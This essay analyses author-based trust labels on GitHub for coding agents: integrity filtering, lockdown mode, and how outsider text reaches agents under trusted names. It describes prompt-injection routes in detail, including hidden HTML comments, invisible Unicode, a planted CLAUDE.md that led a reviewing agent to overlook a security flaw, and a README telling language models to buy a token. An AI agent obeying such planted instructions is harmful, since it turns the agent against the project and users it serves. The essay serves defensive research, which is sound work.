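# Does a trusted author mean injection-free text? Trust labels on what coding agents read

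## What a trust label on repository text claims

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project and acts on it, for example by editing code, reviewing changes or sorting bug reports. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and a few of them write text meant to take control of the agent. One defence is a trust label, a mark on a piece of text that determines whether an agent may read it or act on it. The simplest kind, an author-based label, depends only on the account that posted the text. The system lets through text from the people who run the project and holds back text from everyone else. But these people routinely paste other people's words into their own messages, so a trusted account can post text that an attacker wrote.

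### Repositories and the agents that work in them

GitHub is a website where people store and develop software together. A repository, which GitHub's glossary compares to a project's folder, contains all the project's files and each file's revision history. A commit is a change to one or more files, with a record of who made it and when. An issue is a suggestion, task or question about the project, and anyone can open one on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's collaborators accept or reject. Accepting it merges the proposed commits into the project's code. Issues and pull requests each have a discussion thread, and a comment is a post in such a thread.

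A maintainer has authority over a project and normally the right to change its code. An outsider can post to the project but has no authority over it. GitHub records each account's relation to a project as its author association: owner, member, collaborator, contributor or none. "Contributor" covers people who have had a pull request merged but still cannot change the code themselves, so the label does not indicate authority over the project.

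Agents now do a fair amount of the work in these threads. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a system that researches a repository, plans changes, fixes bugs and opens pull requests. A project can set it to start whenever somebody opens an issue. According to GitHub, when a person assigns the agent an existing issue, it receives the title, the description and all comments posted so far. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, list agents with narrower jobs: triage agents that label new issues and spot duplicates, review agents that comment on pull requests, and agents that run inside a project's automated build and test jobs. Many of these agents hold credentials that let them write to the repository, and some can run arbitrary commands.

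*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub's code in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 workflow files, which define a project's automated jobs, that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Another 2,200 referred to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts are only a rough measure of adoption, because a file may name an agent that rarely runs and the counts cover only three products. The amount of text available for agents to read is easier to measure. Nakibly and Babo's crawl found 29.4 million new public issues and pull requests that month.

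### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in what an AI system reads to make the system follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The operator is the person or organisation the system runs for. Injection is possible because a language model takes in the operator's request, the contents of a file and a stranger's comment as one sequence of tokens (word fragments).

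*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a search box, for example, and a vulnerable program pastes them into its query. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program fixes the structure of the query first and inserts the user's input afterwards, so the database never parses that input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values. English has no such grammar, so "Close the ticket and delete the branch" could be an order, a quotation or a line from last year's meeting notes, and its form doesn't show which.

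Developers mark the boundaries by tagging each stretch of text with its role, such as user message or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds, which limits how much the tags help. An earlier paper, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), introduced the first quantitative measure of how well models separate instructions from data. None of the nine models it tested had a dedicated mechanism for doing so, and rewording the prompts and fine-tuning the models did not reliably produce one without making them less useful.

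Models have become harder to fool since then, but attacks can still succeed, and repeated attempts make success more likely. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, which show that attackers who adapt their text in coding environments succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An outsider who can open one issue can usually open many, so a filter that acts before the model reads anything is appealing.

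### The pasted log

Suppose no account has been hijacked. An outsider opens an issue about a crash and includes a 40-line log of what the program did before it failed. Thirty-nine lines are ordinary, but one is an instruction, disguised as a technical notice, for any AI agent that reads it to do something that benefits the outsider and harms the project.

A maintainer reproduces the crash. Her colleagues are discussing the fix in another thread, so she pastes all 40 lines of the log into a comment there and adds a sentence at the top. The project's coding agent is allowed to read only text posted by maintainers. The filter withholds the outsider's issue but passes the maintainer's comment, so the agent reads the hostile line in the log.

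The filter in this example is realistic. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot processes only pull request comments from users with write permission. The filter also worked correctly, since a maintainer did post the comment. Whether the comment's label was right depends on what we take the label to record.

### Four things a label may record

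**Who posted the text** is the only fact the platform has for certain, assuming people use their accounts honestly. It is also easy to establish, because GitHub computes the author association without anyone reading the text. But GitHub's use of the word "author" can lead people to assume that whoever posted the text also wrote it. Its glossary defines a commit's author as the user who makes the commit, so a developer who commits a page of copied documentation is the page's author in GitHub's sense.

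The account that posted a text is weak evidence of who wrote it. Many projects supply a template for new issues and pull requests, and GitHub copies the template's text into whatever a contributor submits. When Nakibly and Babo used classifiers to find hidden text aimed at AI systems, 7,890 of the 13,141 items that survived both rounds of classification contained only such template text. Outsiders had posted these items, but the projects had written the text. The pasted log is the reverse case, since a maintainer posted an outsider's words.

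A label can also reflect an endorsement, in which a trusted person raises the trust label of text that came from someone else. GitHub's integrity filtering withholds items below a chosen trust level from an agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that an item's level depends on its author and on whether a maintainer has vouched for it, for instance by merging it. A reviewer who merges a pull request has judged that the code is good enough to accept, but may never have considered how an agent would interpret a remark in one of the files. In the running example, the maintainer never endorsed the log as safe, yet her comment gets the same label as if she had.

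**Who could have influenced it.** Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) adopt this reading, the widest, in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They start from Biba's 1977 integrity model, which forbids a trusted process from reading less trusted data, so they need a rule for what counts as less trusted. They treat a region of a page as user-generated, and therefore less trusted, if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays, regardless of who typed the text. A count of open issues is user-generated because outsiders can change it by opening issues, even though a bare number could hardly carry an injection. They deliberately accept a rule this broad because whether someone else can change a region has a definite answer, while deciding whether it could carry an attack takes judgment each time.

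By that standard, the outsider controls all 40 lines of the log, including the 39 that the project's own program printed, because he could have edited any of them before posting. The standard is harder to apply to the sentence the maintainer wrote on top, which she would not have written without his bug report. If that counts as influence, the label would exclude nearly everything in a healthy project, where people write fixes in response to reports and documentation in response to questions. Seip and colleagues drew their rule for regions of a screen, where this difficulty does not arise in the same form. For prose, the rule would have to be limited to words that an outsider could have *chosen*, which leads back to the question of who composed them.

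A defender would still most like to know whether malicious content affected a later action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, treats prompt injection as a problem of tracking this influence. An ordinary activity log may show that an agent fetched a web page and then sent an email, without showing whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user.

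### From "trusted author" to "injection-free"

An author-based label records who posted the text. What the operator wants to know is whether the text contains an attacker's instructions. Getting from the first to the second takes three further conditions, all of which have to hold for the particular passage:

1. The author composed every part of it, or checked the parts she copied.
2. What she saw is what the agent receives.
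3. She does not herself want to steer the agent against its operator.

A trust label already fails for the pasted log because the person who pasted it copied the text from elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues point out that every labelling scheme depends on an initial assignment of origins, and that designers usually simplify this step by treating the user's own input as trusted. They credit the programmer Simon Willison with identifying the resulting problem, which is that if someone can trick a user into pasting untrusted content, the labels are wrong at the source. Later stages of the system rely on those labels and cannot detect the error.

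"Checked" also has to mean that someone considered what an agent might do with the text, which most people don't have in mind when they look over a log. The maintainer may well have read the log, but she was looking for the cause of a crash. She might even have spotted the hostile line and pasted it anyway to warn her colleagues. People on GitHub do this. When Nakibly and Babo searched for typical injection phrases, a good part of the results were vulnerability reports and security discussions quoting attacks. Such quotations are useful to human readers, but an agent that reads them still receives the attacker's words.

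The condition about seeing can fail even for a careful reader. GitHub's pages do not display HTML comments, which are notes set between special markers in the raw text, but most agents receive the raw text. Nakibly and Babo describe the result as two documents, one for the maintainer and one for her agent. Such hidden text is common and mostly innocent. They found it in 3.4% of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, largely as notes to human editors, disused text and markers for software tools. If the hostile line in the log sat inside an HTML comment, and the maintainer copied the raw text of the issue into her own, she would not find the line however closely she studied the finished page. If she had put the log in a code block, where GitHub displays every character as typed, the line would have been visible, though still only one line in forty.

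A project's maintainers seldom have a reason to sabotage their own agent. Still, GitHub Next warns that integrity filtering fails when a maintainer betrays the project's trust or an attacker takes over the maintainer's account. Neither happened in the case of the maintainer with the log.

When one of the conditions fails, the text is usually still harmless, as a typical pasted log is, but the label is no longer a reason to think so. Even when all three conditions hold, a maintainer's honest note to a colleague can send an agent off on the wrong task. That is a nuisance, and sometimes a serious one, but it is not prompt injection because no attacker is involved.

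### Trusted by whom

The condition about intentions applies differently when the agent belongs to somebody else. Maintainers write the README, the text file that visitors to a repository usually see first. Nakibly and Babo note that the agents reading it tend to be visitors' agents, such as a coding assistant that a programmer has asked to build the project's library into her software. Issues and pull requests, by contrast, can come from anyone, and the maintainers' own agents read them. A maintainer who counts as an insider for the project's own agent is therefore a stranger to a visitor's agent.

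Trusted members of a project sometimes attack the agents of people who visit its repository. In the omron-subnet repository, which Nakibly and Babo examined, the lead developer had added a hidden, encoded instruction to the README telling any language model that read it to buy a certain digital token. A label recording that a trusted member of the project wrote this would have been accurate but of no use to a visitor. Nakibly and Babo therefore count hidden text as an attack if it tries to turn somebody else's agent against the person or project that the agent serves, whoever wrote it. Under this definition, a project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

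GitHub's author association describes how an account is related to a project. It can substitute for the operator's trust when the project is the operator, as in the example of the pasted log. Any other operator has to decide separately how far to trust the project, and on which matters. For example, the OpenHands projects include a notice in their pull request template telling AI agents not to edit the section reserved for a human. The notice is a stranger's text to a contributor's agent, but the contributor presumably wants the agent to comply so that his pull request is accepted. He can trust the project on how to fill in its forms without trusting it on what to buy.

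## The case for labelling text by its author

Maintainers already discount what strangers post. GitHub Next opens its argument for integrity filtering with an example in which an unknown account posts an off-topic comment in a busy review thread and a maintainer deletes it. A coding agent would probably read such a comment along with the rest, since "Most agents give equal weight to every comment, issue body, and PR description." Maintainers can't vet everything an agent will see, but they have already decided whom they trust with the project, and labelling text by its author reuses those decisions with almost no extra effort.

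GitHub's version is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for giving agents recurring jobs. A developer writes each job as a text file, with settings at the top and plain-English instructions below, and GitHub runs it on a schedule or when something happens in the repository. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, found 4,533 of these files in 1,528 repositories.

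### How GitHub computes an item's level

The agent requests issues, comments and pull requests through a gateway, a separate program that assigns each returned item one of five trust levels. The gateway removes items below the project's minimum level before anything reaches the model, and logs each removal with the poster's name and the reason. GitHub's reference page defines the levels as follows, from highest to lowest:

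| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch (the project's main line of code), by any author |
| approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests to a public repository from one of its own branches rather than from someone's copy of it; everything in a private repository; trusted platform bots |
| unapproved | Items from contributors and first-time contributors |
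| none | Everything else, including items from accounts with no association with the project |
| blocked | Items from accounts on the project's block list |

A project can choose any of the first four as its minimum. A minimum of "approved" admits approved and merged items and removes the rest. Blocked items never pass, even when the minimum is "none".

A guard written for GitHub's data looks up facts such as the author association and the merge status and attaches tags to the item. A reference monitor then lets the agent read the item only if the item carries every tag the agent requires. The monitor treats the tags as arbitrary strings, so connecting a new source such as Jira, a tracker for tasks and bugs, requires a new guard but no change to the monitor. GitHub Next borrowed this design from decentralized information flow control, an established method for tracking how secret and how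 trustworthy each piece of data is.

Lists and labels can override an item's starting level, and the gateway applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item gets the level blocked.
2. If the item carries a refusal label, which a project uses to hide particular items from agents, it drops to none.
3. If the author is on the project's list of trusted users, the item rises to approved.
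4. If the item carries an approval label, with which a maintainer can admit a single item, it also rises to approved.
5. Otherwise the item keeps its starting level.

The two rules that raise an item's level never lower it, so a merged item by a trusted user stays merged. Because of the order of the rules, a negative judgment always overrides a positive one. GitHub Next's post lists the steps in reverse, starting with the author association and letting later steps override earlier ones, but the two accounts agree on the cases they both cover. The blocking rule has a small gap. Some workflows run setup commands before the agent starts, and the filter on those commands enforces the minimum level but not the block list, so a setup step could still fetch a blocked collaborator's comment.

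If nobody sets a minimum, a public repository gets approved automatically. A private one gets no filter at all.

In the pasted-log example, the outsider has no association with the project, so his issue starts at `none`, no override applies, and the gateway removes it. The maintainer's comment starts at `approved` and reaches the agent with all 40 lines of the log. The wording of the posts does not affect either result.

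### Three levels that do not depend on a trusted author

The top level, called merged, goes to any commit on the default branch, whoever wrote it, on the grounds that a maintainer accepted the change and that a commit, unlike a comment, can't change afterwards. The level therefore records an endorsement. Merging can move an outsider's words straight from the bottom of the scale to the top, above a comment that the project's owner typed herself. If the maintainer with the log had saved it in the repository as a test file, all 40 lines would have ranked as merged.

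GitHub treats everything in a private repository as approved, "since only collaborators can access them", according to an earlier version of its reference page. That is a fair inference about who can post there, but it tells us less about where the text came from, because a company's private tracker may well contain customers' emails and crash reports. Setting the minimum to approved in a private repository excludes only the accounts and items that the team singles out by name or label.

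The third choice concerns bots. GitHub trusts several platform accounts by default, including Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses; Copilot, GitHub's coding agent; and github-actions, the account that a project's automated jobs commonly post from. Projects can add others. It is reasonable to trust Dependabot to behave as GitHub designed it, but a bot's trust level also covers the material it collects elsewhere and assembles into its posts.

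These choices are understandable, since an agent that couldn't read merged code or Dependabot's pull requests would be of little use in most projects. But they make "author-based" only a rough description of GitHub's scheme, which also considers endorsement and, for private repositories, access.

### Lockdown mode

An older, simpler filter comes closer to judging text only by the account that posted it. This is the lockdown mode of the GitHub MCP server, a program that lets agents read and act on GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. In this mode, the server returns items in public repositories only if the person who posted them has push access, meaning the right to change the code. In *Under the hood* (2026), a post from March, GitHub said that Agentic Workflows already supported this mode and promised controls based on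 the author's role in the coming months.

According to GitHub's announcement, an agent that requests a specific issue or pull request by someone without push access gets an error. If it requests the comments, reviews or sub-issues attached to an item, the server returns only those by people with push access. Private repositories are unaffected.

The two filters can give different results for the same item. If a maintainer merges an outsider's pull request, integrity filtering gives it the highest level, but lockdown mode still returns an error because the outsider still can't push. Lockdown mode is therefore stricter about discussions. It doesn't help with files, which contain the outsider's merged code, because the announcement's list of affected requests doesn't include reading a file's contents.

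Lockdown mode also requires permission to look up other people's permissions. In August, Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reported a hands-on trial against a repository to which the tester did not belong. With the mode on, the server refused to return an outsider's issue, as expected, but it also refused to return an issue by someone the tester took to be a maintainer. Both refusals came with the same error message, which showed that the server had failed to look up the author's access. The first refusal therefore shows that the server withholds text when it can't check the author, but not that it can identify an outsider. Withholding the text is the safe way to fail, but it makes the mode nearly useless to a visitor whose agent is reading someone else's project. Integrity filtering avoids some of this trouble because its default for public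 repositories works without additional authentication, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*.

### Why wording cannot defeat the check

The strongest argument for author-based labels is that they don't depend on what the attacker writes. GitHub Next calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game", in which attackers rephrase a payload or split it across several fields until something gets through. When the minimum label is `approved`, an outsider's issue still starts at `none`, however many times he rephrases it.

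Labelling text by its author helps most against repeated injection attempts. If the model is the only defence, each attempt is another chance for it to make a mistake. If the gateway removes a hundred issues, the model never reads them. Impersonation fails for the same reason. A comment written in the style of a senior maintainer might well persuade a model, but the gateway decides by comparing tags, so the style has no effect.

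The check is also predictable. Two people who know an item's author, merge status and labels will agree on its level, and they can use the log to find out why an agent did not see something. The decisions of a classifier that estimates how suspicious a comment looks are much harder to predict or explain.

Filtering by author also reduces the number of people who can easily attack the agent. Without a filter, anyone with a GitHub account can put text in front of it. With the default filter, only people the project can list are able to do so simply by posting, and most of them have a reputation in the project to lose. Everyone else has to get a trusted person or program to carry the text, or take over a trusted account. GitHub's documentation on lockdown mode also lists benefits beyond protection against prompt injection, such as protection from people who flood a project with spam issues to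 overwhelm the agent or use up its budget.

A filter that is on by default also protects the seemingly many projects whose developers never think about prompt injection. Khelifi and colleagues labelled the instructions in 288 workflow files and found that only 9.4% addressed it. This suggests that few developers write a defence of their own. The figure doesn't measure how many projects filter by author, because the study covered only the plain-English part of each file and not the settings, where a project would choose its minimum level.

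Finally, GitHub doesn't present the filter as sufficient, so the objection that some hostile text will get past it doesn't contradict GitHub's position. *Under the hood* starts from the premise that agents "cannot be trusted by default" and assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. *Security Architecture* lists integrity filtering as one of fifteen protective mechanisms, alongside network restrictions, isolation and checks on everything the agent wants to publish.

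### GitInject's test of author filtering

Isbarov and colleagues tested an author filter on live workflows. Their framework, GitInject, creates a temporary public repository and installs an agent workflow, in most cases exactly as the vendor publishes it. It then plants an attack in a pull request or issue, triggers the real GitHub event, checks the result once the job finishes, and deletes the repository. A program looks for any trace the attack would leave, such as a stolen credential in a comment. When success means that a reviewer missed something, a language model judges the review, and the researchers checked each of its verdicts themselves.

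Live testing found attacks that simulators missed. Sixty-nine attack routes could be run both live and in three existing simulators, and fourteen of them worked live. The best simulator classed ten of those fourteen as safe, and the other two missed all fourteen, mainly because a simulator has no real credentials on a real disk.

The full set contains eleven attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The most serious ones use configuration files, in which a project writes standing instructions for its agents. In one, an outsider submits a pull request that adds a security module with a subtle flaw and a CLAUDE.md file. In the file, the outsider tells the reviewing agent that a separate team handles such code. Claude then did not flag the flaw, although it had done so when the file was absent. The attack worked because the workflow loaded the outsider's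 file as if the project had written it. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both of the configuration-file attacks that the researchers tried on them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both.

To compare the defences, the researchers ran the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary review tasks, five times each.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 |
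|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| No stored credentials | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 4 | 5 |
| No Markdown files in the code under review | 4 | 3 |
| Those three together | 4 | 2 |
| Author filter alone | 4 | 0 |
| Author filter with the other three | 3 | 0 |

No other single defence came close to the author filter. But all nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list, so a working filter was almost certain to score zero. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "a property of the suite rather than of the defense". They also point out that the filter would not block a malicious configuration file that somebody had already merged. GitHub's scheme would give such a file its highest level.

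Within those limits, the zero results are reliable. When a model resists an attack in all five runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 43.4%, by the researchers' calculation. The result depends much less on chance when a filter keeps the agent from starting, and the filter works equally well whether or not the model would have followed the instruction.

Another difference is that GitInject's filter checks the account whose action starts the job, whereas GitHub's integrity filtering checks each item the agent retrieves. The Cline workflow, for example, starts when a comment mentions the agent, and then gives the agent the text of the issue it was posted on. The researchers recommend letting only members and owners start it. That stops a stranger from starting the agent, but if a maintainer starts it on a stranger's issue, the agent still reads the stranger's text. Agentic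 Workflows has both kinds of check. By default, only people with write permission or higher can start a workflow, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, and integrity filtering then applies to what the agent fetches.

### What the filter costs outsiders

In the table, the author filter loses one ordinary task in five. That figure doesn't carry over to every project, because the filter refuses automated review to everyone outside the trusted list. A project whose pull requests come mostly from its own staff would lose very little, while a volunteer project that relies on outside contributions would lose automated review for most of the changes it receives.

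GitHub recognises this trade-off, and its documentation names kinds of work for which a project can reasonably turn lockdown mode off if it has other controls. They include sorting new issues, drafting plans from them and detecting spam. An agent can't do these jobs without reading strangers' posts, so projects will tend to relax the filter for the agents that strangers can reach most easily. They will then have to protect those agents in some other way, chiefly by limiting what the agents can do.

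GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance of public repositories, recommends an agent called Repo Assist. It classifies incoming issues with a minimum of `unapproved` and can take only the actions its developer has declared, such as adding a label. GitHub's own definitions contradict the guide's claim that Repo Assist sees all incoming content, so that no report goes unnoticed. A minimum of `unapproved` removes posts from accounts that have no association with the project, such as the one that posted the outsider's issue in Classmethod's trial. Many people reporting a bug to a project for the first time presumably have no association with it either. To see their reports, the project would have to lower the minimum to `none`, where the author filter excludes only blocked accounts.

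### The limitations GitHub states

GitHub Next's post describes two limitations. First, Agentic Workflows tracks secret data but does not yet control where it goes, so integrity filtering can't stop an agent from leaking one repository's contents into another. Second, the gateway would still label comments from a disloyal maintainer or a hijacked account as approved. The post adds that the firewall, the agent's isolation and the limits on its output would reduce the damage.

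The post does not discuss a maintainer who honestly pastes an outsider's log. Neither do the reference page, *Security Architecture* or the later guide to repository maintenance. GitHub's design partly covers this case, because its limits on damage apply to hostile text however it got in. The bigger problem is what GitHub tells maintainers. According to the guide, integrity filtering "keeps untrusted content out of the agent's context", but it only keeps out content from untrusted accounts. A maintainer who believed the guide would have no reason to hesitate before pasting the log.

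GitHub lets a maintainer approve an outsider's issue for an agent to read by attaching a label (the suggested name on the reference page is "safe-for-agent"). To do this, she has to consider whether the issue is safe. If she copies the same text into her own comment, the agent can read it too, but nothing prompts her to consider its safety.

### What a defender can claim

When the default filter is running on a public repository, an outsider cannot put an issue or comment in front of the agent merely by posting it. The text has to come through a person or program that the project trusts. This rules out the easiest attacks, including those that depend on trying a hundred times, and leaves far fewer people able to attack directly.

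She can't say that the text that gets through is free of injection. An outsider can't get past the filter by rewording his text, but he can write a bug report that a maintainer finds worth copying, and a clear report with a relevant log attached is enough. His wording still matters because it has to convince a busy maintainer who is looking for the cause of a crash.

GitHub recommends a minimum level of approved or merged for agents that change code, and lower minimums for agents that only sort and label. This is sensible as long as the levels track danger reasonably well. But it also means that a hostile line that gets an approved label can do more harm, because it reaches the agents with the most power and is presented to them as being as trustworthy as the maintainer's own words. A defender who gives such an agent wider permissions because it reads only approved text would lose some of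 the protection she gained from the filter.

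## How outside text is copied under a trusted name

The main objection to author-based labels is that trusted people and programs routinely repeat strangers' words. Laundering happens when copying, summarising or rewriting gives outside text a trusted label. Most laundering is probably an accident of ordinary work, though the word suggests intent. The simplest form is verbatim copying, which changes only the label.

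Under GitHub's integrity filtering, copying can raise a text's integrity level in two ways. Text becomes "approved" when a trusted account posts it in an issue or comment. It becomes "merged" when it enters the project's main branch, whoever wrote it.

### Copying by hand

The maintainer raised the crash log from `none` to `approved` by pasting it into a comment. Opening a new issue to track the bug and pasting in the outsider's description would have had the same effect. GitHub has a menu command that turns a comment into a new issue and adds a line naming the original poster. A colleague would read that line as attribution, but the filter sets the label by the account that opened the new issue.

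Quoted replies give the agent a little more evidence of where text came from. Markdown, the notation GitHub uses for formatting, marks each quoted line with a ">" sign, which the agent receives along with the words. But the label still covers the whole comment. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds, so a model may give the sign little weight. People also leave the sign out, as they usually do when they paste a log.

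Controls on the original text don't apply to copies of it. Suppose the project discovers the hostile line and adds the outsider to its block list. GitHub's gateway will deny everything he posted, but the maintainer's comment stays at `approved` with his line still in it. A refusal label on his issue doesn't affect her comment either. Somebody has to remember the copy and edit or delete it.

Text copied into the code gets an even higher trust level. Developers often paste an error message into a commit message to explain a fix, and once that commit reaches the default branch, the pasted words are merged. The same goes for an installation guide from a vendor's website or a sample configuration from a forum answer. The riskiest files to copy are probably those that give agents standing instructions, which some editors call rule files, because an agent is supposed to obey them. A developer who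 commits a copy of another project's rule file gives a stranger's instructions the top label. Nakibly and Babo cite work from 2025 in which poisoned rule files hijacked AI coding editors with success rates of up to 84%, though newer models may well do better.

GitHub keeps no record of pastes, so nobody can directly count how often maintainers paste text, but duplicates are an indirect sign. Nakibly and Babo scanned the READMEs of two million popular repositories and found 360,225 stretches of hidden text. After they removed duplicates and very short pieces, and set aside invisible characters to decode by hand, 127,995 distinct snippets remained. The drop suggests that projects reproduce a lot of text that nobody sees on the page, but it doesn't measure how often people paste, because much of the repeated text is standard boilerplate and some of the drop comes from the length limit.

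Their sample of newly created repositories shows similar repetition on a much smaller scale. Three distinct snippets that restrict what agents may do appeared in 14 repositories, and nine that steer what agents write appeared in 19. The sample included forks, which are complete copies of other people's repositories, so some of this repetition may have happened without anyone making a decision about the text.

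### When hidden text survives the copy

GitHub's rendered pages omit HTML comments, so a maintainer who copies an outsider's text from the page doesn't copy any HTML comments in it. She does copy them if she takes the text from the issue's edit box, fetches the issue with a command-line tool, or copies a file's raw contents. If she then pastes the text into a new GitHub comment, the HTML comments are hidden again. They would be visible in a commit message, because GitHub displays commit messages as plain text.

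A person who copies text by hand often leaves out hidden text by accident, but programs usually keep it because they normally work with the raw text. A bot that copies an issue word for word is therefore more likely than a maintainer to pass on an attack hidden in it.

Invisible Unicode characters have no visible shape, but a writer can spell out an entire English message in them. Browsers treat them as part of the displayed text, so they usually get copied even when a person copies from the page. Nakibly and Babo decoded by hand all 1,797 stretches of invisible Unicode in their two million READMEs, and leftovers from copying and pasting were among the innocent explanations they found.

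Some of those READMEs also held copies of a well-known jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The copies were in "awesome" lists, which are collections of links to recommended repositories. A program had generated these lists and imported each repository's description, including invisible characters. The list's owner therefore publishes words chosen by whoever described the original repository. Once the README is on the default branch, GitHub's scheme ranks the commit that contains those words as merged. Nakibly and Babo do not count these copies as instructions aimed at an agent that reads the README, but such an instruction could be copied the same way.

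Styling can also hide text, for example by setting its font size to zero. Package registries and documentation sites may keep such styling, so a developer who reads documentation there and then copies its source file could bring in a passage she has never seen. GitHub strips the styling, so anyone who later viewed the file there would see the passage.

### Default merge messages

When a maintainer merges a pull request, GitHub writes her a default commit message, largely by copying the contributor's words. She can edit the message or accept it as it stands. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three ways to merge. A merge commit keeps all the contributor's commits and adds one that joins them to the project. Squashing combines the commits into one, and rebasing adds them one by one without a joining commit.

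| How the maintainer merges | The outsider's words in the default message | Named author of the resulting commit |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | The branch name and the pull request's title | The maintainer |
| Squash, one commit | That commit's title and message | The outsider |
| Squash, several commits | The pull request's title and a list of the commits | The outsider |
| Rebase | Each commit's existing message | The outsider |

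All of these commits end up on the default branch, so they all get the trust level "merged", whatever name is on them. After a squash, a careful reader can still see that an outsider is the named author. The merge commit is more misleading because it puts the maintainer's name on a title and a branch name that the outsider chose.

A project can choose to copy more. GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022) introduced a setting that puts the pull request's full description into the message, for both squashes and merge commits. The outsider can then write several paragraphs that end up in the project's permanent history. Neither the announcement nor the current guide mentions removing HTML comments from the description. If GitHub copies them, the maintainer could notice them in the box where she edits the message, but by then she has finished reviewing the code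 and probably just wants to merge.

If a program merges a pull request through GitHub's API without supplying a commit message, GitHub uses the default format. Projects that merge automatically after their tests pass may therefore put an outsider's text under a trusted name without anyone having read it.

GitHub can also mark a pull request as merged when nobody merged it, if its commits reach the main code another way, for instance through a second pull request with the same commits. GitHub calls this uncommon, but says it happens even if the pull request did not satisfy the project's branch protection rules. A stranger's pull request that duplicated somebody else's commits could apparently reach the "merged" trust level, along with its description, although the maintainers had only wanted the code. GitHub doesn't say on its reference page whether the filter treats such cases differently.

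### Release notes and dependency updates

GitHub can also draft release notes that list the pull requests merged since the last release by title and credit their contributors. The maintainer publishes the notes under her own name, but the contributors wrote most of the titles. The page that defines GitHub's trust levels covers issues, pull requests, comments and commits but doesn't mention releases, so the level of a release note is unclear. If the maintainer also saves the notes in the project's changelog file, that commit has the "merged" trust level.

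A pull request title can be long enough for an attack. Nakibly and Babo cite researchers who extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents using only pull request titles and issue comments. In release notes, a hostile title would be listed among many ordinary ones, which might make it less persuasive to a model, or just harder for a person to spot.

When Dependabot proposes an update to a package, it copies the package's release notes into the pull request's description so that maintainers can see what changed. The package's developers or their contributors wrote those notes, but GitHub gives the description the level "approved" because Dependabot posted it.

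These features can form a chain. An outsider sends a small, useful fix to a popular package, with an instruction to agents in the title. A maintainer merges the fix and lets GitHub draft the release notes. Dependabot then quotes the notes in pull requests to projects that use the package, where agents with a minimum of `approved` may read them. If one of those projects puts descriptions into its merge messages, the title becomes merged text in a project the outsider has never visited. Each step uses an ordinary feature as intended. A maintainer who reads titles before merging would probably stop this, since the instruction is in plain view.

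An operator whose agent reads Dependabot's pull requests also has to trust the package's developers, and the contributors whose pull request titles they accepted, not to write instructions for the agent. Many projects already run the developers' code, so trusting their text as well seems to add little risk. This is less clear for an outside contributor, because the developers may have reviewed a three-line fix carefully but barely noticed its title.

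### Workflow output posted by github-actions[bot]

Maintainers write the workflows that post as github-actions[bot], but outsiders may supply much of the text. For example, a job might post a summary of new issues every Monday. If it copies the issues' titles and first paragraphs, it republishes text from level none at level approved, because GitHub trusts this bot by default. This happens every week without any action from a maintainer, until somebody changes the job.

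Lockdown mode, GitHub's older filter, originally had the opposite problem. It looked for each author in the project's list of collaborators, according to *Fix lockdown mode permission check*, pull request 2361 to GitHub's MCP server, which the developer kerobbi proposed in April 2026. Many automated jobs hold credentials that can't read the collaborator list. They received an empty list with no error message, so the filter treated every author as untrusted.

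Under the proposal, the filter would look up one author's permission level at a time on GitHub, which any valid credential allows. The proposal also adds github-actions[bot] to a list of trusted bots and has the filter check that list first, so the bot's posts would pass without a permission lookup. The addition is useful because bot accounts never appear among a project's collaborators, so the old check blocked a project's own automation along with strangers.

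kerobbi describes the result as the same trust model, in which the right to change the code makes an author trusted, and notes that the filter still blocks content whenever a lookup fails. That is accurate for human authors. For the bot, it replaces a question about an account's permissions with a standing assumption about what workflows post. The proposal's security notes discuss permissions and data exposure, but not where a workflow gets the words it publishes. An automated review of the change calls the trusted bots "known-safe actors", which is a fair description of the account but goes too far if a reader applies it to the text.

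Some projects already expect their agents to obey workflow comments. Nakibly and Babo found 81 hidden workflow comments containing instructions for a project's own AI. One contained an instruction for an AI code reviewer to change a pull request's title immediately, without asking for confirmation. If a workflow like that copied an outsider's words into its comment, the agent would receive them as part of an instruction it was meant to follow.

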